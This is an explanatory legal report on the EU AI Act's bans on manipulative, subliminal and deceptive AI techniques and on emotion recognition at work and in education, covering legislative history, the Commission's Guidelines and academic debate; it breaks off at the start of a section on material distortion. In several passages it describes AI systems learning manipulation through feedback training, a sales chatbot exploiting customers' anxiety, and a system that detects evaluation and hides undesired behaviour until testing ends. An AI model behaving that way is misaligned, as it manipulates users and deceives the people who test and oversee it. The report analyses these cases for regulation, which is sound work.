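# The EU AI Act's bans on manipulative techniques and on emotion recognition at work and in education

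## What do the two bans say, and how did they come about?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national laws to implement it. Its first recital (recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law) states two aims that can conflict. AI products should move freely within a single market, and people should have a high level of protection for their health, safety and fundamental rights.

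The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines. In the top tier, Article 5 bans practices whose risk the legislators judged unacceptable. High-risk systems, the second tier, may go on sale only if they meet a set of requirements. The third tier carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves everything else unregulated, apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

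Article 5 contained eight bans when the Act passed and has contained ten since 2 December 2026. The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that cause serious harm by influencing people with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The emotion recognition ban, Article 5(1)(f), covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education.

### Who has to obey, and when

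Both bans apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. It can be supplied by any means, including cloud access, a download or an application programming interface (a channel through which one program calls on another). Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for the purpose its maker intended. This covers systems that an organisation builds in-house and never sells.

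The Act does not define "use". The European Commission reads the word broadly, to cover any point in a system's life after it reaches the market or enters service, including when it is integrated into a larger product. For Article 5, the Commission also counts misuse, even misuse that nobody could have foreseen.

The most important actors are providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which the Commission takes to mean being responsible for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. An employer that runs monitoring software is a deployer, but staff who operate the software on its instructions are not. A company that builds a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they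 supply the EU market, and both providers and deployers based outside the EU if their system's output is used there.

Because the emotion recognition ban binds deployers independently of suppliers, an employer that buys voice-analysis software and uses it to track its own staff's moods breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids that use. The supplier must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before it sells the software. How much each must do is less clear. The European Commission would divide the burden according to who in the chain is best placed to prevent the practice, which is sensible but gives companies little help in planning.

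Both bans apply only to "AI systems". Under Recital 12 of the Act, a key characteristic of such systems is their capacity to infer, which means deriving predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the inputs they receive. Software that only executes rules written entirely by people does not qualify. A misleading countdown timer that a programmer coded by hand into an online shop is therefore a matter for consumer law.

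### The wording

The manipulation ban names two groups of techniques: "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a web guide by the German federal network regulator that follows the Guidelines, breaks the provision into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
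2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if all the conditions are met. The third condition, distortion, has two parts. The technique must work by "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person must as a result take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

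The emotion recognition ban is shorter. It forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" (a human being, as opposed to a company) in workplaces and education institutions, except for "medical or safety reasons". It too comes to four conditions, if one counts the exception as the last:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
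2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so at the workplace or in an education institution.
4. No medical or safety reason applies.

The main difference between the two bans is that the emotion recognition ban has no harm condition and no test of altered behaviour. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. Such a call centre breaches the ban as soon as it starts tracking them, whether or not anyone is harmed. A company whose chatbot deceives its users breaches the manipulation ban only if the deception also changes what they decide and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow, so an authority has much more to prove.

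The words "for this specific purpose" appear in the emotion recognition ban but not in the manipulation ban. They appear to protect an organisation that brings in a general system for another task when the system is merely capable of reading emotions.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament then each decide on amendments and negotiate a common text. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. European Sources Online, a documentation service, dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, the Parliament's to 14 June 2023 and their informal deal to 9 December 2023. The two bans changed considerably during this process.

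| Version | Techniques | Link to behaviour | Harm | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | "In order to" distort behaviour | Physical or psychological | No ban |
| Council, December 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Physical or psychological | No ban |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, by way of an impaired decision | Significant | Ban in workplaces, education, law enforcement and border management |
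| Final Act, June 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, by way of an impaired decision | Significant | Ban in workplaces and education, with a medical and safety exception |

The Commission proposed four bans, which Stanford HAI's briefing *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists as subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, illustrated the ban on subliminal techniques with a talking toy that leads a child into dangerous behaviour. The example fits the text badly, because the child hears every word the toy says and the manipulation need not be subliminal. The Commission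 was already worried about more kinds of manipulation than its wording covered.

Some critics opposed such a ban, but the legislators kept it. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, called the fear of technological mind control unfounded, argued that other laws already protected people, and warned that the ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI in Europe.

The Commission's wording covered techniques deployed "in order to" distort behaviour, which reads as a requirement of intent. The Council's main change was to cover techniques with either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so a system that does this without anyone having planned it could also qualify. That matters for software that learns by trial and error which messages work, since its makers may never have chosen the method it ends up using. The Council also slightly raised the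 required likelihood of harm, from "likely" to "reasonably likely".

Parliament reworked the rest, broadening the ban in some ways and narrowing it in others. It added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, a change that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also traces to Parliament's amendments, and it extended the protection from individuals to groups. It also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which opened the ban to financial loss; *Recital 29* of the final Act mentions adverse effects on "financial interests". But harm of any kind now had to be significant, and an authority also had to prove an impaired decision, which the Commission and the Council had not required.

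Parliament introduced the ban on emotion recognition. The Commission and the Council had both favoured regulating the technology without banning it. Parliament's version covered law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions, with no exception for medicine or safety. The final negotiations removed law enforcement and border management from the ban and added the exception. Police and border guards can therefore still use emotion recognition under EU law, though the Act lists emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban as high-risk.

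Limiting the emotion recognition ban to workplaces and education is odd if the worry is mainly about the science. Recital 44 cites serious concerns about whether such systems work at all, given how much the expression of emotion varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. Those doubts apply at a border post as much as in a classroom. The recital's other reason, the imbalance of power between employer and worker or between school and pupil, better explains the final scope. But a traveller facing a border guard is hardly in a stronger position, so the limit looks like the result of a compromise.

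The negotiators kept nearly all of Parliament's text on manipulation. They moved its exception for approved therapeutic uses with the patient's informed consent out of the article and into the recitals, in a different form. Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, still refers to harm that is "likely". The last change, which appears in the published Act, made this "reasonably likely", the Council's wording from 2022. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July.

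### The Commission's Guidelines

Phrases such as "purposefully manipulative" or "significant harm" leave much open to interpretation, and Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the bans. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after companies had to start complying.

The European Commission's Guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a national judge or regulator who disagrees with the Commission may depart from its reading. The Commission acknowledges this in the Guidelines and adds that its examples are only indicative, because each case needs its own assessment. For the Guidelines, it consulted a broad range of providers, deployers, civil society groups, academics, public authorities and business associations. It also consulted the Parliament, and it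 consulted the member states through the AI Board, a body of national representatives. It has promised to review the text regularly as experience builds up.

Although the Guidelines are non-binding, they carry weight in practice. National authorities have little else to rely on, and Article 99 of the Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set their rules on penalties. The Commission also supervises some AI systems itself, through its AI Office, and will apply its own interpretation to them.

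Sources differ on the date of the Guidelines. In February 2025, the European Commission adopted its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), with the Guidelines attached in English. Versions in all official EU languages followed on 29 July 2025, so BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, places their enactment in July. The content does not seem to have changed in between, since the opening paragraphs of the text dated 29 July, which the website Deceptive Patterns reproduces from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), match the February wording.

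### What lies outside the Act

Article 2 excludes certain activities from the Act's scope, so a practice can meet every condition of a ban and still be lawful under the Act.

The largest exclusion is for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the system's purpose rather than on who operates it, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can be covered. If a security agency's system also serves ordinary policing or a humanitarian mission, the Act applies to that other use. There is no general exclusion for law enforcement, and the European Commission notes that the EU's own agencies Europol and Frontex have to comply. A narrower exclusion covers authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations that use AI when they cooperate with the EU on law enforcement or judicial matters, if they offer adequate safeguards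 for fundamental rights.

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, as well as systems that exist solely for scientific research. A laboratory may therefore study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI system, and a developer may experiment with techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and data protection law and the ethical standards of research still apply under both exclusions.

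The Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The European Commission interprets this exclusion strictly. It treats anyone who regularly earns money from the activity as acting professionally, and it does not count crime as purely personal, so the exclusion does not cover a fraudster who runs a manipulative chatbot from home. The Act exempts some free and open-source systems from its obligations, but not those that fall under Article 5.

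Both bans apply in every EU member state. Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements that may exempt them from a few of the Article 5 bans on law enforcement uses of AI, because those bans are based on the EU's powers over data protection. The arrangements don't cover the bans on manipulation and emotion recognition, which are based on the EU's powers over the internal market.

### When the rules began to apply

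Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The fines for breaking them took effect on 2 August 2025, so a company that broke either ban before then did not risk a fine under the Act. The maximum fine is EUR 35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The next change came with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, known as the Omnibus, that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of the two bans unchanged but added two others, which have applied since 2 December 2026. These ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Guidelines of 2025 do not cover these additions, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes on its web page *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence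 Act*.

In the new bans, the legislators specified more carefully who must do what. A provider breaks them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has failed to build in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system for that purpose. The manipulation ban has no comparable rules. To work out how much prevention the law requires, a provider has to rely on general principles and on the Commission's remarks about who is best placed to act.

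The Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An employer that relies on the medical or safety exception can therefore run an emotion recognition system for another year before those rules apply. High-risk systems already on the market at that point will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 5 has no such exemption, so even systems that were on sale long before February 2025 have had to comply with both bans since then.

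## Which techniques count as subliminal, manipulative or deceptive?

The manipulation ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Act defines none of these terms, so the European Commission supplies definitions and examples in its Guidelines. The Commission says authorities should interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act, but its definitions are often broader than that principle suggests. A system that uses a technique fitting one of these definitions breaches the ban only if it also meets the ban's other conditions.

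### Subliminal techniques

"Subliminal" means below a threshold, which in psychology is the threshold of conscious perception. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect what a person does, and the subjective threshold when the person notices it. Subliminal stimuli lie between the two. For example, a word on a screen is subliminal if people report not seeing it but behave measurably differently from people whose screen was blank.

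Most of the European Commission's examples fit this description. An AI system might flash text or images during a video, play words too quietly for the listener to notice, mask them with other sounds, produce faint physical sensations, or hide one image inside another. Another example covers stimuli that the human senses cannot detect at all under normal conditions. Taken literally, this example makes little sense, because a stimulus below the objective threshold affects nobody and so cannot distort behaviour.

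The last two examples stretch the word "subliminal", because neither needs a hidden stimulus. In "misdirection", a system draws attention to some content so that the person misses other content. In "temporal manipulation", a system alters the person's sense of time, causing impatience and dependence. The person can see the content in both cases and is unaware only of how the technique affects them. A shopping app that highlights the expensive option and puts the cheap one in small grey type still shows both, and someone who loses track of time watching a video feed has still seen every video.

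The Commission included such cases because its general test counts a technique as subliminal if it can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. This test is almost word for word the "broad definition" that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under their "narrow definition", which is the usual one in psychology and marketing, the person must be unaware of the stimulus itself.

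The choice between the two definitions matters a great deal, because Bermúdez and colleagues list several common kinds of influence that only the broad one covers:

- Advertisers can match an advert to a viewer's personality. In one Facebook experiment, adverts that fitted people's predicted personality led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, though other researchers have questioned the method.
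- Uber discouraged drivers from ending their shifts with messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The target was arbitrary, but it made logging off feel like a loss.
- In a 2014 study, changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants noticed nothing.
- Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, may change people's preferences in the course of learning to satisfy them.

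Their case for the broad definition rests partly on the Council's 2022 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques. Its recital mentioned imperceptible stimuli and then "other subliminal techniques" that people may be unable to resist even when aware of them. Recital 29 of the final Act replaces that phrase with "other manipulative or deceptive techniques". Although the Commission adopted the broad test, this change weakens the argument for it, since the legislators seem to have kept "subliminal" for imperceptible stimuli and called the rest "manipulative or deceptive".

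Bermúdez and colleagues deny that their definition covers too much. They argue that many AI systems, such as those that manage energy use in a factory, are not meant to influence anyone's decisions, that a "technique" must produce its effect predictably, which excludes occasional accidents, and that the ban also requires harm. The harm requirement is their strongest argument. The other two exclude little of what happens online, because they would include systems that refine their messages through repeated testing and personalisation, as much digital marketing does. Huawei Technologies funded the work, although a technology company would presumably prefer the narrow definition.

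In *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, Neuwirth and Migliorini (2023) prefer to replace "subliminal" with "transliminal", meaning across the threshold. They argue that most mental processes run below the threshold of awareness, and that the threshold differs between people and within one person over time. They also want judges to consider the senses in combination. The varying threshold is a practical problem for any regulator who uses the narrow definition. A tired user may miss a flash that a rested user notices, so no laboratory can certify that an image is subliminal for everybody.

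They also warn about brain-computer interfaces, devices that read brain activity. Researchers have extracted private data, including PIN codes, from users' brain signals by showing them carefully chosen stimuli. The European Commission gives a similar example, a game whose headset covertly trains players' brains to reveal bank details. This looks more like stealing information than influencing a decision, and it is not obvious how it would meet the ban's other conditions.

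### What experiments on subliminal influence have found

The popular belief in subliminal advertising goes back to James Vicary, a market researcher who in 1957 reported an experiment on more than 45,000 cinema-goers. According to Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024) in *Regulating AI*, he flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" on the screen for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds, and reported that sales rose by 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.7% for popcorn. Vicary later admitted that he had made up the data, according to *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (2015).

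Genuine experiments have found much smaller effects. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which put the effect of subliminal advertising on consumer choice at r = 0.059. A correlation coefficient (r) of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.059, the advertising accounts for about 0.35% of the variation in what people choose.

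Some later experiments reported positive results. In *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, people's sensitivity to a subliminal advertisement depended on how much they sought out intense experiences. The review *Subliminal Priming* (2018) describes an experiment by Karremans and colleagues in which a drink's brand name influenced which drink people chose. It also describes studies that found no reliable evidence of strong effects on consumers. According to Replication Index, a blog on psychological research, the positive results depend on restrictive conditions and are not robust even then.

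The evidence is firmer for simple laboratory tasks. In masked priming, an experimenter flashes a word or picture (the prime), hides it behind another image, and measures how it affects the response to what follows. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet pooled such studies in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* and found a significant effect, so unconscious information can influence behaviour to some degree.

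It is less clear whether the influence lasts long enough to matter. Bermúdez and colleagues cite research in which it left no trace beyond a tenth of a second, and other work suggesting that it triggers only actions the person already intends. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* reports that a McDonald's logo participants had not consciously seen still affected how they categorised the word "MCDONALD'S" more than five seconds later, but this does not show that the logo would affect what they buy. *How not to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) raises doubts about the basic method, concluding that many past experiments, including its authors' own, fall short of good standards for showing that an effect was unconscious.

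Research on words that people come across incidentally, often in plain sight, finds larger effects. *On priming action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues) summarised 352 effect sizes from 133 studies and found an average of d = 0.33 to 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation. *Priming Behavior* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) also found a moderate average effect on behaviour. Studies in which participants can read the words but don't notice their influence test the broad definition, not the narrow one.

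But this literature has a poor replication record. In the best-known experiment, from 1996, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with more participants and automatic timing, and found no such effect. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that a meta-analysis cannot repair selective reporting in the studies it pools. *Priming MAY Work* (2026), on the same blog, accepts that priming may work under some conditions but finds that Dai and colleagues did not establish which. A regulator therefore cannot infer from the averages that a particular technique works in a given product.

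AI might make subliminal messages more effective. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a system could learn each user's threshold of perception, adjust the length of a flash to it, try out many messages and keep those that worked. They found no concrete evidence that anyone had used AI to manipulate people subliminally. Better timing would help if past effects were weak because the same flash length does not suit everyone, but it would achieve little if subliminal influence is itself weak.

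Replication Index considers open persuasion the more plausible danger, because an AI system that can identify which arguments, flattery or social pressure work on someone does not need to hide its messages. Present evidence supports this view. An authority would also find it hard to show that a flashed image made someone take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Parliament's addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban therefore probably matters far more in practice than the original ban on subliminal ones.

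### Purposefully manipulative techniques

The European Commission considers techniques purposefully manipulative if they are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement), psychological weaknesses, or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. The Commission's examples include background sound or images that make users anxious enough to change their behaviour, and a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

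The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have had a purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on errors by AI chatbots, reads it that way and criticises the ban for expecting absolute proof of manipulative purpose. The Commission, however, would apply the ban even where no human meant the system to manipulate, because the ban concerns the technique that the system deploys. A model may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. If answers that mislead the raters get higher ratings, training will reinforce those too.

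On this reading, the purpose belongs to the software. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the verb "deploys" treats the system as a strategic actor and that "purposefully" attributes a guilty mind to a statistical process. It concludes that the Act regulates an entity that does not exist in current AI.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, offer a way round this, building on earlier work in computer science. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists where changing the person increases the system's reward in training. As for intent, a system aims at an outcome when four conditions hold:

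1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can recognise when the outcome has happened.
3. It predicts that the action will lead to the outcome.
4. The outcome is advantageous to it.

A sales chatbot might earn reward for every completed order and be able to choose among many replies. It meets all four conditions if it regularly tells hesitant customers that they will regret waiting, and does so because its model predicts that these words produce orders. This conclusion doesn't require any claim about what the chatbot wants. The third condition is the hardest to check from outside because conversation records contain the system's replies but not its predictions.

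The European Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". It would not treat the system as using purposefully manipulative techniques, provided that the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental", but Franklin and colleagues use the word for effects that arise by chance rather than from a systematic pattern that serves an outcome. On that understanding, one alarming sentence in a million conversations would be incidental, but regularly alarming customers who are about to leave would not be, even if the developers had not expected it.

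The exception's two conditions, that the behaviour is incidental and that the provider took precautions, do not fit together well. Whether behaviour is incidental depends on how it arose, not on how careful the provider was. If incidental behaviour is not "purposeful", it should fall outside the ban with or without precautions. The Commission's version works more like a defence for careful companies. That gives providers a good reason to test their systems for manipulation, but it is hard to find in the wording of the Act.

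### Deceptive techniques

Zhong and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which distorts the form of a person's judgement (how they weigh things up), from deception, which corrupts its content by supplying false information to a mind that otherwise works normally. For example, Uber's message to its drivers did not deceive, because the driver really was $6 short of $40, but it exploited a known bias about losses.

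The European Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. It reads "purposefully" as applying only to manipulative techniques, although the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" could equally apply the word to both. As with manipulation, no human has to intend the deception. Because the definition covers "misleading" information, literally true information can still count as deceptive. This partly answers the argument in *Beyond Accuracy* that the ban cannot reach chatbot output that is accurate but leaves people with a false impression.

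Impersonation is the clearest case. The Commission describes a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend or relative with a synthetic voice to scam them. The Act separately requires chatbots to tell people they are machines, and people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to label them. The Commission expects such labels to reduce the risk of deception but does not treat them as a complete defence, since labelled content may still distort people's behaviour.

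Research supports that caution. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a study in which some users believed a chatbot was human even though it had identified itself as a machine. The paper also cites growing evidence that such disclosures can increase people's trust in a system.

Another of the Commission's examples is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The description closely follows a passage in Franklin and colleagues, who define deception as creating a false impression of a system's goals, capabilities, operations or effects. Such a system deceives its testers, but the people harmed may be users who never saw the test. An authority could argue that the deception distorted the testers' decision to approve the system. That argument might work because the ban covers harm to "another person", but the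 case is very different from the scams that the provision seems mainly to target.

Chatbots also produce falsehoods by accident, which engineers call hallucinations. The European Commission writes that a generative system which does this "may not" count as deceptive, given the state of the technology. It mentions three circumstances in particular:

- The provider has properly informed users of the system's limitations.
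- The provider has built in safeguards that keep such errors to a minimum.
- Nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive contexts, such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely.

A warning alone does not satisfy the other two points, so the Future of Privacy Forum is too generous when it summarises this as an exemption for providers that warn their users. The third point also depends partly on the deployer. A clinic that puts a general chatbot on its website to advise patients is using it in a sensitive context, whatever the provider intended. This alone does not make the chatbot deceptive, but the provider and the clinic can no longer rely on the Commission's reassurance.

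### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban leaves advertisers, charities and doctors free to persuade people. The European Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert influence that undermines autonomy. It describes persuasion as an open appeal to reason and emotions that uses accurate information and explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. Very few adverts meet that last requirement. Much ordinary commercial influence is therefore too open to be clearly manipulation but not open enough to count as persuasion.

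Consent can make an otherwise prohibited technique lawful. For example, the Commission does not consider a language-learning system manipulative if it uses subliminal techniques with the learner's free and informed consent. The learner cannot perceive the individual stimuli but has agreed to their use in general.

Consent may not always be enough. Neuwirth and Migliorini argue that in the data economy it no longer protects dignity or self-determination, because people routinely accept intrusions for reasons as slight as convenience. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, a framework for judging the ethics of influence, add that informed consent is hard to obtain when lay people cannot understand a system or have no comparable alternative. The language course is an easy case because the learner wants what the system is designed to do. Consent given through a clause in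 a shopping app's terms of service would be far less convincing.

The European Commission also asks whose interests the influence serves. It contrasts a company that openly analyses customers' emotions to improve its service with one that does so secretly to offer more expensive products when a customer is most likely to buy. The companies differ in both openness and motive, so the example does not show which difference matters. Motive alone is a poor test, because an honest salesperson argues for the seller's benefit and a well-meaning relative can manipulate someone for their own good. In another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking escapes the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm, not because it counts as persuasion.

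The Commission also considers whether a system complies with other laws. In its view, a system that meets the transparency and consent rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more likely to be using lawful persuasion, and one that evades them is probably manipulating people. This helps companies, which already keep records of their compliance, but it does not define manipulation. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) counts at least seven EU laws that address dark patterns (interface designs that steer users against their interests) and finds that none defines manipulation either.

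Recital 29 gives advertising and medicine some protection. Under it, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not "in themselves" manipulative. The Commission therefore considers personalised adverts acceptable unless they use one of the three kinds of technique in the harmful ways that the Act prohibits. An authority still has to decide whether a particular advert does so.

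Professionals may use even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation if they follow the applicable law and medical standards and obtain explicit consent. Franklin and colleagues, writing about Parliament's earlier version of this exception, warned that the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapies. The final wording similarly depends on medical standards, and few such standards may exist for an app that offers "wellness" support without a clinician.

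### How philosophers define manipulation

Philosophers have argued for decades about what separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. The Commission's definitions combine several of their answers, which sometimes conflict.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. This account fits online services well, because a company may know a lot about its users while they know little about its methods. It is also close to the Commission's remark that manipulation is in most cases covert.

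The main objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and threats to withdraw friendship. The target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening and gives in anyway. Franklin and colleagues use the same example and conclude that covertness is a good indicator of manipulation but not part of its definition. Recital 29 supports this view, since it covers techniques that people recognise but cannot resist.

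On another account, manipulation bypasses reason. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give examples such as flooding people with irrelevant information, repeating a claim until it seems true, and appealing to fear. But manipulators can also exploit people's reasoning. A politician who does not care about religion may quote the Bible so that devout voters will think he shares their faith. This works only because the voters draw a sensible inference from what they hear.

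The philosopher Robert Noggle's account focuses on the person who exerts the influence. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), he describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Persuasion does this too, but manipulation on his account involves a form of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that, on this view, manipulators try to make someone violate what the manipulators themselves regard as norms of belief, desire or emotion. A liar wants the victim to believe something the liar thinks is false, and someone who uses a guilt trip wants the victim to feel more guilt than the manipulator thinks appropriate. The account covers open manipulation and the insincere politician, but *Interpersonal Manipulation* ultimately rejects it.

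Trickery is hard to attribute to AI because it requires an intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) quotes Noggle's definition, in which an agent "intentionally influences" someone's attitudes. If a sales system learns to exploit anxious customers without anyone planning it, there may be no manipulator in this sense, but the Commission would still apply the ban.

The accounts give different answers in cases like the following. The verdicts apply the definitions above, and some are open to dispute.

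| Case | Guidelines | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scam chatbot imitates a relative's voice and asks for money | Deceptive | Yes | Doubtful: the victim reasons well from a false belief | Yes |
| A companion chatbot openly makes a user feel guilty about logging off | Manipulative, if the user cannot resist | No | Doubtful: the user has an apparent reason to stay | Only if someone intended unwarranted guilt |
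| A language course flashes words, with the learner's informed consent | Not manipulative | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A sales system learns, unplanned, to exploit customers' anxiety | Manipulative | Yes, if customers do not notice | Probably | No, for want of an intention |

The second and fourth cases matter most in practice because a system can fall into either pattern without anyone designing it to. The Commission's broad mix of criteria covers both cases. A test for hidden influence alone would miss the guilt trip, and a test for trickery alone would miss the unplanned sales tactics.

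A different dispute concerns autonomy, which the Commission mentions in its accounts of all three techniques. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate empirical proof. If that is right, showing that a technique was manipulative would not be enough for an authority to conclude that it damaged someone's autonomy. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, considers the ban too narrow and proposes another definition, "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition captures both open and hidden exploitation well but would leave out benevolent manipulation.

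### Should the Act have defined its terms?

Franklin and colleagues complained in 2023 that Parliament's text did not define its central concepts, and proposed a definition for each. Zhong and colleagues made the same complaint and thought that developers, auditors and lawyers needed worked examples. The final Act added no definitions. With fines this high, companies can fairly expect to know in advance what the ban covers.

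"Subliminal" has attracted the most criticism. Cohen (2023) argues that the concept does not fit what AI can do, which is to find and exploit weaknesses in an individual's decision-making. Grady, who opposed the original ban, saw it as a revival of an old panic. According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Leiser would delete the term and base the provision on a list of specific psychological techniques and the harms they cause. Denemark's *Regulating the Unseen* (2025), by contrast, uses the term so broadly that it no longer has much to do with perception, counting deepfakes, targeting by psychological profile and the amplification of messages by bots as subliminal methods of disinformation.

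The best argument for leaving the terms open is that any list of techniques would soon be out of date. Franklin and colleagues concede this about the psychological traits a system might exploit, since psychologists have yet to discover many of them. A closed list would also let companies avoid the listed techniques and switch to ones it omitted. Neuwirth and Migliorini see a similar advantage in the Act's flexible definition of AI, which can adapt as technologies develop and combine.

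As a compromise, the legislators could have written general definitions into the Act and added examples that the Commission could update. Companies would then have had binding criteria without a closed list. Instead, the general definitions are in non-binding Guidelines, and the definition of subliminal techniques is wider than the wording of the final recital suggests. A company facing a fine for a subliminal technique that its users could plainly see could reasonably argue that the Commission's definition goes too far. An authority could avoid that argument by calling the technique manipulative instead, but it would then have to address the Act's requirement that the technique be "purposefully" manipulative.

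## When is behaviour materially distorted, and does intent matter?

Material distortion, the manipulation ban's third condition, means that a person's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired and that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

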